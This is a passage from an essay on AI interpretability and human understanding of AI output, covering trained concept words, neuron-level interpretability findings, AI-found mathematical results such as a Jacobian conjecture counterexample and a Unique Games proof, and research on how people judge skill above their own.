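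The researchers also trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. This concept came closer to being the machine's own and is hard to define in human terms. Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts that contained five examples instead. The word let people ask for these answers without being able to say what they had in common.

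An overseer should be careful with explanations that pass this kind of test. The researchers checked a description by giving it to a model and seeing whether it changed the model's behavior in the same way as the new word. "Lack" did fairly well on this test, but a human reader would have learned almost nothing from it. To find out whether people understand a description, researchers would have to give it to people and ask them to predict what the model will do.

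### How many neurons have a nameable job

Coining words for parts of a network makes sense only if the parts have reasonably stable roles. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if you count a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate signals. This challenged the view most researchers had come to hold, that single neurons lack stable roles because each seems to respond to a mixture of unrelated things. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

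The two findings support each other, but they are not the same. A neuron could serve several functions in different contexts and still serve only one at a time.

If Cammarata is right, people may be able to name much more of a network than they thought. But a neuron may have a single role that people can't name, and such neurons would be a good place to look for the alien concepts that Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope are rare. Even if people understand most neurons, they may not be able to follow a particular decision. If a decision depends on 20 neurons and each has an independent 90% chance of having a clear role, all 20 roles will be clear only about 12% of the time.

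### Proofs that people can check before they understand them

Mathematics is a harder test than chess because a proof is supposed to show why something is true. In 2026, AI systems produced many results that people could confirm long before they could explain them, and a few that people explained almost immediately.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture belongs with the quick ones. The conjecture concerns maps that move points around using only addition and multiplication. A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. If it is the same everywhere and isn't zero, then no two points that are close enough together can land in the same place. The conjecture was that no two points anywhere could then land in the same place. On July 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a map that breaks this rule in three dimensions, and credited the AI model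 Claude Fable with work that led to it. With *x*, *y* and *z* as the coordinates of a point, its three new coordinates are

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand. Checking that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes longer but needs no more insight. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that their computer-checked verification dates from the day of the announcement.

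The check doesn't explain why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that in this form the map looks like a "massive miracle". The determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, and all of them cancel, although the three formulas have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

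Yet Tao's post, dated one day after the announcement, already includes an explanation. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can be split in three ways into one factor and the product of the other two. Multiplying the two parts gives the same cubic each time, so three starting points lead to one result. But anyone who knows that the single factor has a root close to 1 can tell which factor it is. Starting points that are close together therefore lead to different results, while some that are far apart lead to the same one, which the conjecture said could not happen.

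Tao still has to cut the construction down to three dimensions and show that the resulting surface is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He can verify this last step by calculation, but he has no completely satisfying geometric reason for it. The explanation makes the formula look less strange, and it also provides information that the formula alone does not. Tao found that there are essentially three ways to cut the construction down, and that only one of them gives this result.

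How much of the result remains unexplained depends partly on what counts as an explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that some simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but they leave the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction also produces the coefficients, up to a change of variables, but part of the construction is still surprising.

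The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was much harder to follow. Suppose that many people must each choose a colour, and that for certain pairs a rule says which colour one person must have, given the other's. If some choice of colours satisfies every rule, finding one is easy, because one person's colour settles the colours of everyone connected to them. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard once even a few rules have to fail. With enough colours, finding a choice that satisfies just 1% of the rules would be NP-hard, even if some choice satisfies 99%. Nearly all computer scientists take NP-hard to mean that no fast method exists.

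OpenAI released an AI proof of a conjecture on October 6, 2026, along with several hundred other results. The proof came with a machine-checked certificate in Lean. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans had so far understood hardly any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, but that it felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". It mentioned earlier work without explaining its relevance, and much of it made no sense to her on first reading.

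Struggling with a paper on the first evening doesn't show that its idea is beyond people. Good human papers can also take specialists months to absorb, and this one was badly written. Human researchers were also not far behind. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT, who had spent seven years on related questions, had already proved a weaker result with two doctoral students. When they heard rumours of OpenAI's proof in September, they wrote up theirs in three days to publish first. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had simplified the 3SUM proof by the time they published it, whereas nobody has read the Riemann proof.

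These cases don't yet form a reliable sample. The Jacobian formula fits on three lines, so mathematicians could start looking for an explanation within minutes. Results that people can explain also become blog posts and lectures, while the others stay in online folders. Judging human understanding of AI mathematics by the explanations in circulation would be the same mistake as judging AlphaZero's ideas by the ones the grandmasters learned.

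Even after Lean checks by machine that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, somebody has to make sure that it means what mathematicians think it means. Many of OpenAI's results had no such check. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Huxiu reports that the day after the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts and repaired fourteen because of a sign error.

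### Recognising someone better

Moshkovitz had good reason to keep reading a proof that seemed to make no sense, because a computer had verified it. Without that verification, a busy specialist might reasonably have thrown it away. In most fields people have no such check and must recognise superior work by their own judgment.

Experiments suggest that less skilled people are poor judges of other people's skill. For *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students a test of English grammar. Several weeks later, they asked students who had scored in the top and bottom quarters to mark five other students' tests each. The marks given by the top students had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, against 0.37 for the bottom students. The bottom students also kept overrating themselves after seeing better work than their own.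 Dunning and Jeremy Cone later reported that people are better at identifying the worst performers than the best.

A simple example shows why the best performers are harder to spot. Suppose a judge who would get 12 of 20 multiple-choice questions right marks other people's tests against her own answers. She gives a perfect test 12 marks, because it differs from hers on the eight questions she got wrong. Another candidate shares ten of her right answers and five of her wrong ones, and gets everything else wrong. She gives that test 15 marks, although only ten of its answers are right. The better a test is than hers, the more of its correct answers she will mark as errors.

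The grammar students are only a rough guide to how people would judge a superior mind, because they were judging other students and could check answers only against their own sense of grammar. When results are visible, even a poor judge can recognise superiority. People who didn't understand AlphaGo's move 37 could still see that it won the game. Similarly, a beginner who can't follow any of the plans in a game between two chess programs can see which program wins, and after a hundred games can be sure which is stronger.

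The risk is greatest when the results of work arrive late or never, because brilliant work and nonsense can then look the same to someone who understands neither. On the day after OpenAI's release, a reader without using Lean would have had trouble telling the strange proof of the Unique Games Conjecture from the three manuscripts the company withdrew.
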